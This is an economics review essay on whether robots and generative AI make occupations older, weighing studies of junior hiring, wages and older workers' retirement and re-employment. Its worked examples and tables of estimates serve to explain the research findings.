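Pay is another way to tell which age group machines compete with. In *Missing Routine Work*, Duncombe (2024) studied West German workers in the 1980s, when factories were adopting computer-controlled machine tools and the first industrial robots. She measured an occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks that were routine and manual in 1979. One standard deviation is 19 percentage points, the difference between a locksmith (52 percent) and a welder (71 percent).

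That much extra exposure cost men aged 25 to 30 about 4 percent of their annual earnings, compared with about 1 percent for men aged 45 to 50. Men of all ages in exposed occupations were more likely to change occupation, the youngest slightly more so, but they tended to move to lower-paid work, so being mobile didn't protect young men. Losses were generally smaller among women, and the youngest women had no similar loss, though the data for women are less reliable because many worked part-time.

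Duncombe's best explanation is that young workers did more of the manual tasks that machines took over. But the share of workers who often needed manual dexterity fell by only about two percentage points with each additional ten years of age, which seems too little to explain a fourfold difference in losses. Collective bargaining could have protected older workers, but she found no clear difference between industries with high and low union membership.

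These results fit the first half of Asriyan and colleagues' prediction, that junior pay falls. They don't show the predicted later rise in pay, since the young men's earnings still hadn't recovered after ten years.

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared US commuting zones between 1990 and 2007 and found that robots reduced jobs and pay mainly for people aged 35 to 54. The effects were mild for people over 55 and absent for those over 65. This supports their view that robots compete with middle-aged production workers. In Germany, by contrast, young entrants lost most, and stronger job protection there could explain the difference.

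Job losses among middle-aged workers can also raise the shares of young and older workers, even when their numbers don't change. If an area has 30 young workers, 50 middle-aged and 20 older ones, and five of the middle-aged lose their jobs, the older share rises from 20 to 21 percent and the young share from 30 to 32 percent.

### The same exposure, an older or a younger workforce

Two industries with the same exposure to robots can end up with different age mixes, depending on whose tasks the robots take, who gets any new tasks and how employers adjust. The table shows five industries that each start with 50 younger and 50 older workers, with one task per worker. Robots take 20 of the 100 tasks in each industry.

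| What happens | Younger | Older | Older share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots take 20 junior tasks | 30 | 50 | 62.5% |
| Robots take 20 senior tasks | 50 | 30 | 37.5% |
| Robots take 10 of each | 40 | 40 | 50.0% |
| 10 of each, but employers retrain older workers and hire 20 fewer young people | 30 | 50 | 62.5% |
| 10 of each, and 20 new tasks appear, 15 of which go to younger workers | 55 | 45 | 45.0% |

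The first and fourth cases end with the same age mix, even though the robots in the fourth were no better suited to junior tasks than to senior ones. An ageing workforce alone is therefore weak evidence that robots replaced junior work.

The last case resembles the findings of *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age* (Deng, Müller and colleagues, 2023), which compared 116 German manufacturing plants that adopted their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with plants that had none. After adopting robots, the plants hired more young people, and the share of workers aged 20 to 35 rose. No age group lost jobs overall.

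Deng and colleagues argue that robots take over tasks from workers of all ages but also create new tasks, which young workers learn more easily and have more years to benefit from. Experience still mattered in some occupations. Employment rose mainly among the young in low- and medium-skilled work, among the middle-aged in engineering and technical jobs, and among older workers in management.

A simpler possible explanation is that rising demand would have made the plants younger even without the robots. A factory with growing orders may buy robots and hire staff at the same time, and, as Autor and Dorn pointed out, growing employers mostly hire young people. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that rising demand could affect their results.

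Their findings appear to contradict those of Dauth and colleagues, but both could be right. Suppose four competing factories each hire ten young people a year. One installs robots, takes business from the others and starts hiring 15, while the other three cut back to seven each. The workforce at the factory with robots gets younger, but the industry now hires 36 young people a year instead of 40. Deng and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind.

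*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models experts who train novices. In the model, automation reduces the number of novices each project needs. Because wages can't fall below zero, novices can't fully pay experts for their training, so experts may automate even when the long-term loss of skills exceeds the immediate gain. Asriyan and colleagues report that Afrouzi and colleagues (2026) also find that automating junior tasks can reduce learning when employers don't take the full value of that learning into account.

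But automation may also let each expert run more projects. An expert who runs five projects with four novices on each employs 20 novices. If automation cuts the number to three per project, the expert would employ 24 novices when running eight projects, but only 18 when running six. So if two professions automated the same share of novices' work, the one whose business grew faster could end up with more young people.

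## Has generative AI made exposed occupations older?

Exposed occupations in the United States have become older since generative AI arrived, but only because they have fewer young workers. From early 2023 to early 2026, the occupations where AI's abilities grew most lost workers under 30, while the number aged 50 to 64 barely changed. This loss appears in both a national survey and payroll records, but it is less certain how much of it AI caused.

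The change is recent. *Looking for evidence of AI impacts in the age structure of occupations*, an online analysis of official employment figures, tracked the shares of workers under 25 and aged 25 to 34 in 17 exposed US occupations, from tax preparers to proofreaders. It found no general decline by 2024, although journalism had lost young workers since about 2021. The analysis didn't include customer service representatives, who account for much of the later decline.

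### Scoring AI as it improves

An exposure score based on a single AI model goes out of date when better models appear, so Dominski and colleagues scored each occupation at four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) and agents (which use software to carry out whole tasks). They estimate that chatbots came into wide use at work in March 2023, reasoning models in January 2025 and agents in January 2026.

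They split O\*NET's 19,281 tasks into 99,157 smaller pieces. Three language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated every piece at every stage. This gives three figures for each task, all from 0 to 100:

- A is the percentage of working time that AI could save.
- B is the percentage of the task that AI could complete to a professional standard without a person.
- C is the percentage on which people keep an advantage, because it needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgment.

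The task's exposure is the average of the three, with C reversed:

- exposure = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

Suppose chatbots could save 30 percent of the time spent answering customers' letters and complete 20 percent of the task alone, while people keep an advantage on 70 percent. Exposure is the average of the first two figures and the remaining 30 percent, on which people have no advantage, so it is (30 + 20 + 30) / 3, or about 27. If agents raise the first two figures to 60 and 50 percent and reduce people's advantage to 40 percent, exposure rises to (60 + 50 + 60) / 3, or about 57.

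An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with more weight on tasks that more of its workers do. The average occupation scored 12 before generative AI and 45 at the agent stage. Scores rose by 65 points for computer programmers and by 9 for dishwashers.

Dominski and colleagues use this increase, not the final score, to compare occupations. The increase correlates more strongly with the share of workers who say they use generative AI at work (0.71) than the final score does (0.57). They report results per standard deviation of the increase, which is about 12 points, roughly the gap between the average office occupation and the average computer occupation.

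### Fewer workers under 30

The main comparison uses the Current Population Survey for the first halves of 2023 and 2026. It tests whether employment changed differently in occupations whose exposure rose more, relative to occupations whose workers were similar in age, sex, race, education and region.

The table shows how much the number of workers differs for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes (a fall of 8.2 log points is a fall of 7.9 percent). Figures in brackets are not clearly different from zero.

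| Age | All | Without a degree | With a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | −8.2 | −9.8 | (−2.9) |
| 30–49 | (+0.7) | (−3.1) | +4.5 |
| 50–64 | (−0.8) | (−1.3) | (+3.1) |

Total employment fell by 1.9 log points, which is not clearly different from zero. The loss of young workers alone would produce a fall of about that size, since people under 30 hold about a quarter of all jobs. Among full-time workers, the share under 30 fell by 1.6 percentage points. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs.

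Dominski and colleagues made the same three-year comparison for years before ChatGPT and found that the number of workers under 30 fell by only 0.7 log points, which is also not clearly different from zero. Exposed occupations were therefore not already losing young workers nearly as fast as they did later.

Losing some young workers has only a small effect on the share of older workers. In 2023, 18.9 percent of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations were under 30 and 30.8 percent were aged 50 to 64. If the under-30 group shrank by 8 percent and the other age groups stayed the same size, the share aged 50 to 64 would rise to 31.3 percent. These occupations were already older than the least exposed quarter, where 32 percent of workers were under 30 and 25 percent were 50 to 64.

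Dominski and colleagues also followed each occupation quarter by quarter as its exposure rose. Among people aged 50 to 64, added exposure was associated with an unemployment rate about half a percentage point higher and a working week about 20 minutes shorter. This is weak evidence of harm, because the three-year comparison shows no clear change in either measure, but it doesn't support the idea that AI has made these jobs better for people over 50.

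The 8 percent figure for young workers depends heavily on the first half of 2026. Three-year comparisons that end in 2025 give a fall of 3 to 5 percent, and the quarter-by-quarter method gives about 5 percent. The estimate jumped from 3.2 log points for the period ending in late 2025 to 8.2 for the period ending one quarter later. AI agents came into wide use around then, but sampling error could also explain a jump this large. A range of 3 to 8 percent seems safer than either figure alone.

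### The youngest workers in payroll records

Payroll records include far more young workers than the survey. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure and found that, by September 2025, employment at ages 22 to 25 had fallen 16 percent in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed.

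That figure comes from comparing jobs within the same firm. The model explains the number of young workers in each firm, exposure group and month using three terms:

- log of expected employment = firm's usual level for that exposure group + firm's overall change that month + exposure group's change that month

The second term removes anything that affects a whole firm, such as a lost contract or higher interest rates. Suppose a firm has 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If a lost contract cuts both groups to 80, the model estimates no effect of exposure. If the exposed group falls to 67 while the other falls to 80, the model estimates a relative decline of 16 percent, because 67 is 16 percent less than 80.

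The updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extended the data to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment at ages 22 to 25 had fallen by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by 10 percent in the other three. This put the most exposed groups 19 percent below the others, at an index of 89 against 110. The same calculation gave a gap of 15 percent with data to July 2025, so the gap has widened. The increase should not be measured from the 16 percent figure, because the 19 percent figure was calculated without firm-level controls.

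The firm-level estimates have become smaller. After the economists improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations, the relative decline within firms was about 7 percent for the most exposed group and 11 percent for the next most exposed. When they apply their stricter August 2025 rules for which firms to include, the estimate for the most exposed group is no longer clearly different from zero. Differences between firms may therefore explain more of the gap than the 2025 results suggested.

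The table shows how employment changed at each age from November 2022 to June 2026. The first column compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed. The other two use Anthropic's records of Claude use. One shows the change for each standard deviation of use that replaces a person's work, and the other for each standard deviation of use that assists it. All figures are percentages, and those in brackets are not clearly different from zero at the 10 percent level.

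| Age | Most exposed compared with least | More use that replaces work | More use that assists work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.8 | (+1.6) |
| 26–30 | (−4.8) | −3.6 | (+1.0) |
| 31–34 | (−1.4) | (−1.7) | (+1.4) |
| 35–40 | (+0.1) | (−1.4) | (+0.4) |
| 41–49 | (+3.1) | (−0.8) | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | (−0.9) | (−0.6) | +1.5 |

In the payroll data, as in the survey, people over 50 neither gained nor lost much overall. The two sources differ on how far up the age range the losses go. In the payroll data, the losses are mostly among workers aged 22 to 25. The survey estimate for everyone under 30 implies a gap of about 21 log points between the most and least exposed quarters of occupations. A gap that large is hard to explain without substantial losses among teenagers or people in their late twenties. The payroll sample leaves out part-time workers, which may be one reason for the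 difference.

### Hiring or departures?

Both sources suggest that the young workers are missing because employers hired fewer of them. In the payroll data, a gap in the hiring of young workers opened between exposed and other occupations after 2022, but the rate at which young workers left their firms fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others.

In the survey's linked monthly interviews, for each standard deviation of added exposure, the number of young people without degrees entering an occupation each month fell by about 1.5 for every 100 already there. Most of the fall was in people arriving from unemployment or from outside the labour force, and departures did not rise. These estimates are noisy, but they fit the unemployment figures, since young people who had worked in exposed occupations were no more likely to be unemployed than before.

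This also helps explain why, according to Dominski and colleagues, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no rise in unemployment among recent college graduates up to the summer of 2026. Young people who can't get an exposed job may take another one. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses, leaving total employment at ages 22 to 25 only about 2 percent lower. In the survey, most of the decline is among young people without degrees, whom a study of graduates would miss.

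The unemployment rate among graduates of all ages rose by about half a percentage point for each additional standard deviation of occupational exposure, even as mid-career graduates gained jobs. Dominski and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more turnover.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues (2026) found that the market for AI-exposed jobs started to weaken in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so generative AI can't explain the decline. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, also dates the fall in hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and Britain to 2022.

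The payroll records show that the pandemic accounts for part of the decline in young employment in exposed occupations. By mid-2020, young employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, was about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, and that this reversal was complete by November 2022. The other 17 points took relative young employment well below its pre-pandemic level.

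The decline continued for more than three years, including after interest rates had started to fall. A correction after over-hiring should have stopped when employment returned to normal. A temporary cause is therefore unlikely, but this doesn't show that AI is the cause, because some other lasting change could have started in 2022.

The survey's pre-ChatGPT comparison doesn't settle this point, because it ends in the third quarter of 2022 and would cover only the first few months of a decline that began that spring. Comparing 2025 with 2022 gives a fall of 4.4 log points among workers under 30, about half the main estimate.

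### Remote work

Remote work is the most serious rival explanation, because many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. Beginners may be harder to train over video calls, which would give employers a reason to hire experienced people. Dominski and colleagues report that Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) attribute about two-thirds of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they accounted for remote work.

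Dominski and colleagues tested this by adding measures of remote work to their three-year comparison.

| What the comparison holds fixed | Change in workers under 30, log points |
|---|---|
| No measure of remote work | −8.2 |
| Change in the share working remotely | −7.6 |
| Share working remotely at the start | −5.7 |
| Both | −4.7 |
| Share of hours worked remotely | (−4.4) |

The further spread of remote work after 2023 explains almost none of the decline. But occupations that already had a lot of remote work lost more young people, and accounting for this reduces the estimate by up to nearly half. The last figure is no longer clearly different from zero, and the one above it is only just clearly different from zero.

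It is hard to say which of these figures is best. Occupations with a lot of remote work usually involve working with text and data on a computer, which is also the work AI does well. Controlling for remote work could therefore remove some of AI's own effect, while leaving it out could attribute to AI losses that remote work caused.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis with payroll data and got the opposite result. When the model included both AI exposure and remote work, each standard deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.5 percentage points in the young share of new hires by 2025, while remote work had no negative effect. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and identified junior workers by role rather than age. Until someone reconciles the two datasets, remote work remains a plausible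 explanation for part of the decline.

### How general is the pattern?

In the payroll data, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, the best comparable national survey, the relative fall was only 2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.1.

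The payroll and survey results are similar for professional, information and financial services, where the relative fall in young employment in exposed occupations was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young employment growing almost 25 points faster in exposed occupations, while the payroll data show it falling behind by 7. Professional, information and financial firms also employ 34 percent of the young workers in the payroll sample, but only about 22 percent of those in the survey. The 19 percent gap is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country.

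Education may also explain part of the decline, because exposed occupations employ more graduates and the pandemic disrupted young people's schooling. Comparing occupations with a similar share of graduates cuts the payroll estimate from 18 to 9 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this adjustment may be too large, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The Current Population Survey results already account for the education of each occupation's workers, which makes it less likely that education explains the whole decline.

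Three 2026 studies that Dominski and colleagues cite find that AI has had little effect on young workers in the Nordic countries. They use government records that cover almost all workers, which leaves little room for sampling error or an unusual mix of firms. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the effects of AI in Denmark were smaller than 1 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that labour laws, measures of AI use and statistical methods could all help explain why results differ between countries, but nobody has shown which matters. The Nordic results count against the idea that exposure to AI leads to fewer young workers wherever employers have access to it.

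### Does AI replace beginners?

Comparative advantage could explain the American pattern if AI replaces what beginners know but complements experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. A new accountant knows the rules, which a language model can also supply. An experienced accountant knows, in addition, which client tends to forget invoices. If AI supplies the rules cheaply, employers gain less from hiring the beginner, much as they do when robots take over junior tasks.

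The best evidence that generative AI has made exposed occupations older comes from comparing occupations where it replaces work with those where it assists. Where people mostly hand work over to Claude, employment fell among workers in their twenties and hardly changed among those over 40. Where they mostly use it as an assistant, employment grew slightly faster for workers over 40. A general shortage of jobs for young people wouldn't obviously produce this difference. Employment of experienced workers also grew faster in occupations that depend more on tacit knowledge, even compared with others that employ a similar share of graduates.

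Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that in productivity experiments, AI tends to help novices most on simple tasks, with mixed results on complex ones. If so, AI should shift comparative advantage towards the young in simple work. But they warn that some novices may only be pasting in what the AI wrote, which looks more like automation than learning.

AI can reduce the number of jobs for beginners even when it makes them more productive. Suppose a call centre has 10 beginners who each handle 10 calls an hour and 10 experienced staff who each handle 15, for a total of 250. AI raises the beginners to 14 calls and leaves the others at 15. If the number of calls stays the same, the centre now needs only about seven beginners with its experienced staff. If it makes the reduction by not replacing beginners who leave, its workforce becomes older, even though AI raised younger workers' output more.

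### Or have firms stopped hiring?

A general hiring slowdown could produce a similar pattern without any change in who is good at the work. Suppose one occupation hires 100 people a year at age 18 and another hires 100 a year at 22, and nobody leaves. Each has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. If both halve their hiring for three years, the first still has 400 workers in that age range, because the missing recruits would be under 22. The second has only 250. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so they resemble the second occupation.

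Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21, so the age at which people start work can't be the whole explanation. But hiring and departure rates have fallen for all ages since 2022, in both exposed and less exposed occupations. A fall in hiring hurts young workers most, whether or not AI is better at their tasks than at their older colleagues' tasks.

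The occupations behind the decline fit both explanations. Office and administrative jobs employ 13 percent of young workers but account for 42 percent of the under-30 estimate in the Current Population Survey. Customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter of the estimate. The number of representatives under 30 fell by about 23 percent in three years, or more than 200,000 people. Computer and mathematical jobs, where exposure rose most, account for only 2 percent. Excluding computer occupations also hardly changes the payroll results, although the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 percent below its 2022 peak in September 2025.

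Much customer service work consists of answering common questions from written instructions, so it is a natural place for AI to replace beginners. But high exposure alone isn't enough, or programming would have contributed more to the decline. Clerical work had also been losing young workers for decades because of computers. That older trend can't fully explain the recent fall, because more exposed occupations lost more young workers than less exposed ones in the same broad occupational group. The decline also remains clear, at 6.2 log points, when all office jobs are excluded.

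Dominski and colleagues compare exposed jobs with less exposed ones, such as nursing and food service, where young employment held up or grew. About two-fifths of their estimate comes from occupational groups with below-average increases in exposure. Strong demand for young nurses would make office work look worse by comparison, even if AI had nothing to do with it.

Young people may also be avoiding exposed occupations because they expect AI to take the jobs, as a reader of the earlier 17-occupation analysis suggested. Employers would then have to offer more to attract them, as they did with teamsters before the motor truck. So far, starting pay for young workers shows no obvious link to AI exposure. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because lower demand from employers could be holding pay down at the same time.

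A small change in comparative advantage could produce these results. The ratio of workers aged 50 to 64 to workers under 30 rose by about 7.6 percent for each additional standard deviation of exposure. In the Roy model with θ = 2, a 4 percent rise in older workers' relative productivity would produce the same increase.

But such a rise should also attract older people from other occupations, and there is little sign of that. In the linked survey data, slightly more people aged 50 to 64 entered exposed occupations from unemployment or outside the labour force, while fewer switched in from other occupations. The total number entering didn't clearly change. AI may well have made beginners less valuable to employers, but it has not yet drawn many older workers into the jobs beginners would have taken.

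## Does new technology make older workers leave sooner?

New technology has made some older workers leave sooner and others stay longer. Computers pushed out some who didn't learn to use them, while people who used computers tended to retire later. Since the launch of ChatGPT, Americans aged 55 and over in AI-exposed jobs have lost most of their earlier advantage in staying employed. When older workers leave an occupation, their share of it falls, which counteracts the ageing caused by weak hiring of young workers.

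### Layoffs, avoidance and longer careers

In a study for the Center for Retirement Research, the economist Geoffrey Sanzenbacher describes three ways AI could change when older people stop working. For example, a 60-year-old news editor might be laid off because AI checks so much of the spelling and facts that the newspaper needs fewer editors. An editor who isn't laid off might still retire, or switch to work without AI, to avoid learning the software. Or AI might take over the dull parts of the job and leave more time for developing stories, so the editor earns more, or enjoys the work more, and stays until 68.

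Layoffs and avoidance lower an occupation's share of older workers, and longer careers raise it. The same software can have all of these effects on different people, so a change in the average exit rate shows only which effect is larger.

What people do after leaving a job gives some indication of why they left. A laid-off editor will often look for another job and so count as unemployed, while one who quits to avoid AI is more likely to retire. But the distinction isn't reliable, because losing a job often leads to early retirement.

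Pizzinelli and Tavares give another reason some careers could get longer. Many of the jobs they expect AI to complement allow people to work from home, which suits older workers' preferences. If AI creates more of these jobs, more people may choose to keep working.

### Computer users retired later

*The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers* (Friedberg, 2003) found that older Americans who used computers retired later than those who didn't. An earlier version (Friedberg, 1999) reported that non-users were 25 percent more likely than users to leave work between 1992 and 1996.

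Friedberg found that approaching retirement, not age alone, explained why older workers used computers less than people in mid-career. Someone who plans to retire next year has little reason to learn to use a spreadsheet, so the later retirement of computer users doesn't show that computers lengthened careers.

Using a computer may lead people to retire later, or people who plan to retire later may be more likely to learn to use one. To separate these effects, Friedberg predicted whether an older worker would use a computer from the computer use of mid-career workers in the same type of job. A 35-year-old's computer use doesn't depend on when a 60-year-old colleague plans to retire, so if older people retire later in jobs where most 35-year-olds use computers, the computers may be part of the reason.

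In a draft covering 1992 to 1994, this method suggested that using a computer lowered the chance of retiring by 30 percent. The 1999 results were inconclusive, though they pointed the same way, especially at ages 55 to 59. The 2003 article concludes that computer use led some people to delay retirement. The evidence for this is reasonable but not very strong, because jobs with many computers also tend to be less physical and better paid. Friedberg controlled for many job characteristics, but some of these differences may remain.

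### People who didn't learn left earlier

Hudomiet and Willis (2021), in *Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life*, studied what happened to older workers who fell behind. They measured a "knowledge gap" for each type of worker and year from 1984 to 2017:

- knowledge gap = chance that a computer is useful in the job × chance that the worker can't use one, if it is useful

NBER's *The IT Revolution and Labor Market Activity of Older Workers* (2021) assumes that people in their forties learn to use computers whenever their job calls for it. In its example, 70 percent of secretaries in their forties use word processors, compared with 60 percent of those over 50. On that assumption, computers would also be useful to 70 percent of the older secretaries, but one in seven of those can't use them, so the gap is 0.7 × 1/7, or 0.1.

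Hudomiet and Willis linked Current Population Survey interviews a year apart, which gave them 2.6 million observations of workers aged 50 to 69. They first compared the same type of worker in years with larger and smaller gaps. They then compared older workers with younger ones in the same occupation and year, which controls for anything that affects everyone in the occupation, such as falling demand.

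A gap of 0.1 raised the share of older workers who left the labour force each year by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 8 percent. Gaps of this size were common in skilled occupations in the late 1980s and early 1990s. If the whole effect fell on the one in ten workers who lacked the skills, those workers' chance of leaving would have risen to between 18 and 22 percent.

The same gap lowered older workers' annual earnings by about 2.5 to 7 percent and made them more likely to switch from full-time to part-time work. In the more reliable comparison with younger colleagues, the gap had no effect on unemployment. Older workers who fell behind seem to have left the labour force instead of looking for another job.

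The effect was largest in office and administrative jobs, where a gap of 0.1 raised yearly exits by 2.4 points. The same gap raised exits by 1.8 points among women overall and 0.7 among men. Among the self-employed, the effect was 0.3 points, which is not clearly different from zero. Hudomiet and Willis suggest that office workers had less choice about using computers than professionals did. The result for the self-employed fits this explanation, since they can more easily keep their old methods.

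Friedberg's findings suggest that Hudomiet and Willis's estimates may be somewhat too high. If a generous early-retirement offer persuades many older workers in an occupation to leave, they will also have less reason to learn computing beforehand. The knowledge gap would then widen because people were about to retire, rather than causing them to retire. Hudomiet and Willis say they know of no economic argument for an outside factor that changed both computer use and retirement at the same time, but early-retirement offers could be such a factor.

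### How both findings can be true

Friedberg compared computer users with non-users, while Hudomiet and Willis studied older workers who lagged behind in jobs where computers were useful. Computers could therefore have lengthened the careers of people who learned to use them and shortened those of people who didn't.

This also helps explain why the effects differ so much in size. Friedberg's non-users included people such as cleaners, who rarely needed computers and so had no reason to leave when offices bought them.

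The overall effect on an occupation depends on how many of its older workers learn to use the new technology. Suppose 8 percent of an occupation's older workers leave each year. After computers arrive, the exit rate falls to 7 percent for those who learn to use them and rises to 18 percent for those who don't.

| Older workers who don't learn | Overall exit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5% | 7.6% |
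| 9% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 9.2% |

In this example, computers lengthen the average career if more than about 91 percent of older workers learn to use them, and shorten it if fewer do. The effect can also reverse over time. The knowledge gap in the United States had largely disappeared by the mid-2010s, as people who had learned computing earlier in their careers reached their fifties and sixties.

Office jobs had the largest computer-related rise in early exits by older workers. Yet routine occupations, many of them clerical, aged faster than others, so the loss of young workers must have outweighed these exits.

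### Exits since ChatGPT

Sanzenbacher used the same survey to test whether AI has changed how often people aged 55 and over stop working. Each person had a job at the first interview, between January 2014 and April 2025, and answered again a year later. Sanzenbacher excluded follow-up interviews from March 2020 to December 2021 because of the pandemic, and also excluded people whose year between interviews included the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

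Before ChatGPT, older workers in more exposed jobs tended to have longer careers. An exposure score one standard deviation higher (18 points out of 100) went with a 0.55 percentage point lower chance of having stopped work a year later, after accounting for differences in education, earnings and other characteristics. After ChatGPT, this gap shrank by 0.50 percentage points, leaving almost no difference between more and less exposed jobs.

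The next table gives the predicted share of older workers in six jobs who stop working within a year, in order of AI exposure.

| Job | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% | 0.2 |
| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% | 0.6 |
| Maintenance and repair workers | 12.3% | 13.4% | 1.1 |
| Management analysts | 10.5% | 12.2% | 1.7 |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% | 2.2 |
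| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% | 2.4 |

The programmers' exit rate rises by more than a quarter but remains the lowest of the six. If these rates held for ten years and nobody returned to work, 40 of every 100 programmers aged 55 would still have a job at 65 under the old rate, compared with 31 under the new one. For painters, the figure would be 23 at either rate. The more exposed jobs still mostly have lower exit rates, probably because they are less physical, pay more and require more education.

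These are predictions from the general relationship between exposure and exits, not counts of people who left each job. If AI affected accountants but not programmers, the method would still predict a rise in exits for both.

It is unclear how the additional departures split between unemployment and leaving the labour force. Each standard deviation of exposure raised the chance of being unemployed a year later and the chance of having left the labour force by 0.28 percentage points each, but only the rise in unemployment is statistically significant. This is probably because far fewer older workers become unemployed than leave the labour force, which makes a change of the same size easier to detect in unemployment.

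There is little sign so far that people are retiring to avoid AI. The chance that people described themselves as retired rose by only 0.02 points, although many older workers are wary of the technology. In surveys that Sanzenbacher cites, 18 percent of workers aged 50 to 64 used generative AI, far below the rate for people in their thirties and forties. Among workers aged 55 and over, 28 percent saw AI only as a threat and 18 percent only as an opportunity. Some older workers may have moved to jobs that use less AI, but the study covers only people who stopped working altogether.

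Sanzenbacher warns that these results are early and that other events could have affected them. Cuts in government research spending may have hit exposed jobs especially hard, which would exaggerate the effect of AI. Growth in AI start-ups may have created temporary demand for people such as data scientists, which would hide some of the effect. The market for exposed jobs was also weakening in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Everyone in the "before" group had their first interview by November 2021, so some of the apparent effect of AI could reflect that earlier downturn.

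### Finding work again after a layoff

A layoff changes an occupation's age mix for longer if the worker doesn't come back, and older workers are less likely to find another job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers 3.3 million Americans who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years, for example because their employer closed or their position was abolished. By January 2026, 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6 percent of those aged 65 and over.

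In the previous survey, 52.5 percent of displaced workers aged 65 and over had left the labour force, compared with 8.8 percent of those aged 25 to 54, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *65.7 percent of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2024* (2024). Some of the older workers would probably have retired soon anyway, so the layoffs didn't cause the whole difference.

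Older people also seem to have more difficulty after losing AI-exposed jobs. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an analysis by Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei of more than 15,000 displaced workers. People who had lost exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find new work than other laid-off workers. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over, compared with three weeks for those under 35.

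A two-week difference is small, and we can learn little about people near retirement from a group that starts at age 35. Mei also found that workers who lost exposed jobs were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. That estimate is less certain because the survey took place in January 2026, less than a year after nearly all of the 2025 job losses.

Mei's earlier research on technology-related job losses since 1979 is more informative about why older workers struggle. People who had spent less time in the job they lost did better afterwards, which Mei attributes to their skills being less specific to one occupation. This fits Koca's German estimates, in which specialists lose more than generalists when they change occupation. Lost seniority pay could also explain the pattern.

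Young people can therefore lose more jobs to AI while older people account for more of the permanent departures. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Old to Adjust*, models this by giving each displaced worker a yearly rate of retraining successfully, r, and a yearly rate of giving up, g. If these rates stay constant:

- chance of leaving work permanently = g / (r + g)

Levy Yeyati assumes that younger workers retrain at a rate of 0.20 and older workers at 60 percent of that, or 0.12, and that older workers give up at a rate at least 0.03 higher. If younger workers give up at a rate of 0.02 and older ones at 0.05, the chance of leaving permanently is 0.02/0.22, or 9 percent, for a younger worker and 0.05/0.17, or 29 percent, for an older one. If a technology displaces 60 younger and 40 older workers, about five of the younger and 12 of the older leave permanently. Older workers are then 40 percent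 of those displaced but about two-thirds of those who leave permanently.

Even so, differences in re-employment have only a small effect on an occupation's age mix when older and younger workers are laid off at the same rate. Suppose employers lay off a tenth of each group in an occupation with 250 older and 750 younger workers. If 57 percent of the laid-off older workers and 73 percent of the laid-off younger workers return to the same occupation, it ends up with about 239 older and 730 younger workers. The older share falls from 25 to 24.7 percent.

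### How many departures would offset weak young hiring?

The share of older workers in an occupation stays constant only if the numbers of older and younger workers change by the same percentage. In the flow example, cutting young hiring from 100 to 50 reduced the number of younger workers by 6.7 percent, from 750 to 700. To keep the older share at 25 percent, the number of older workers would also have to fall by 6.7 percent, from 250 to 233. About 42 older workers would have to leave each year instead of 25, raising the exit rate from 10 to 16.7 percent.

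This gives a simple rule for a single year:

- rise in older exit rate needed = fall in young hiring / number of younger workers

Hiring here falls by 50 and there are 750 younger workers, so the exit rate has to rise by 6.7 percentage points to offset this. If the hiring cut lasted five years, the rate would have to reach about 23 percent in the fifth year, because the same number of departures would come from a smaller group. The 1.0 to 1.4 points that Hudomiet and Willis found for a knowledge gap of 0.1 would offset a fall in young hiring of only about 8 to 11 people a year.

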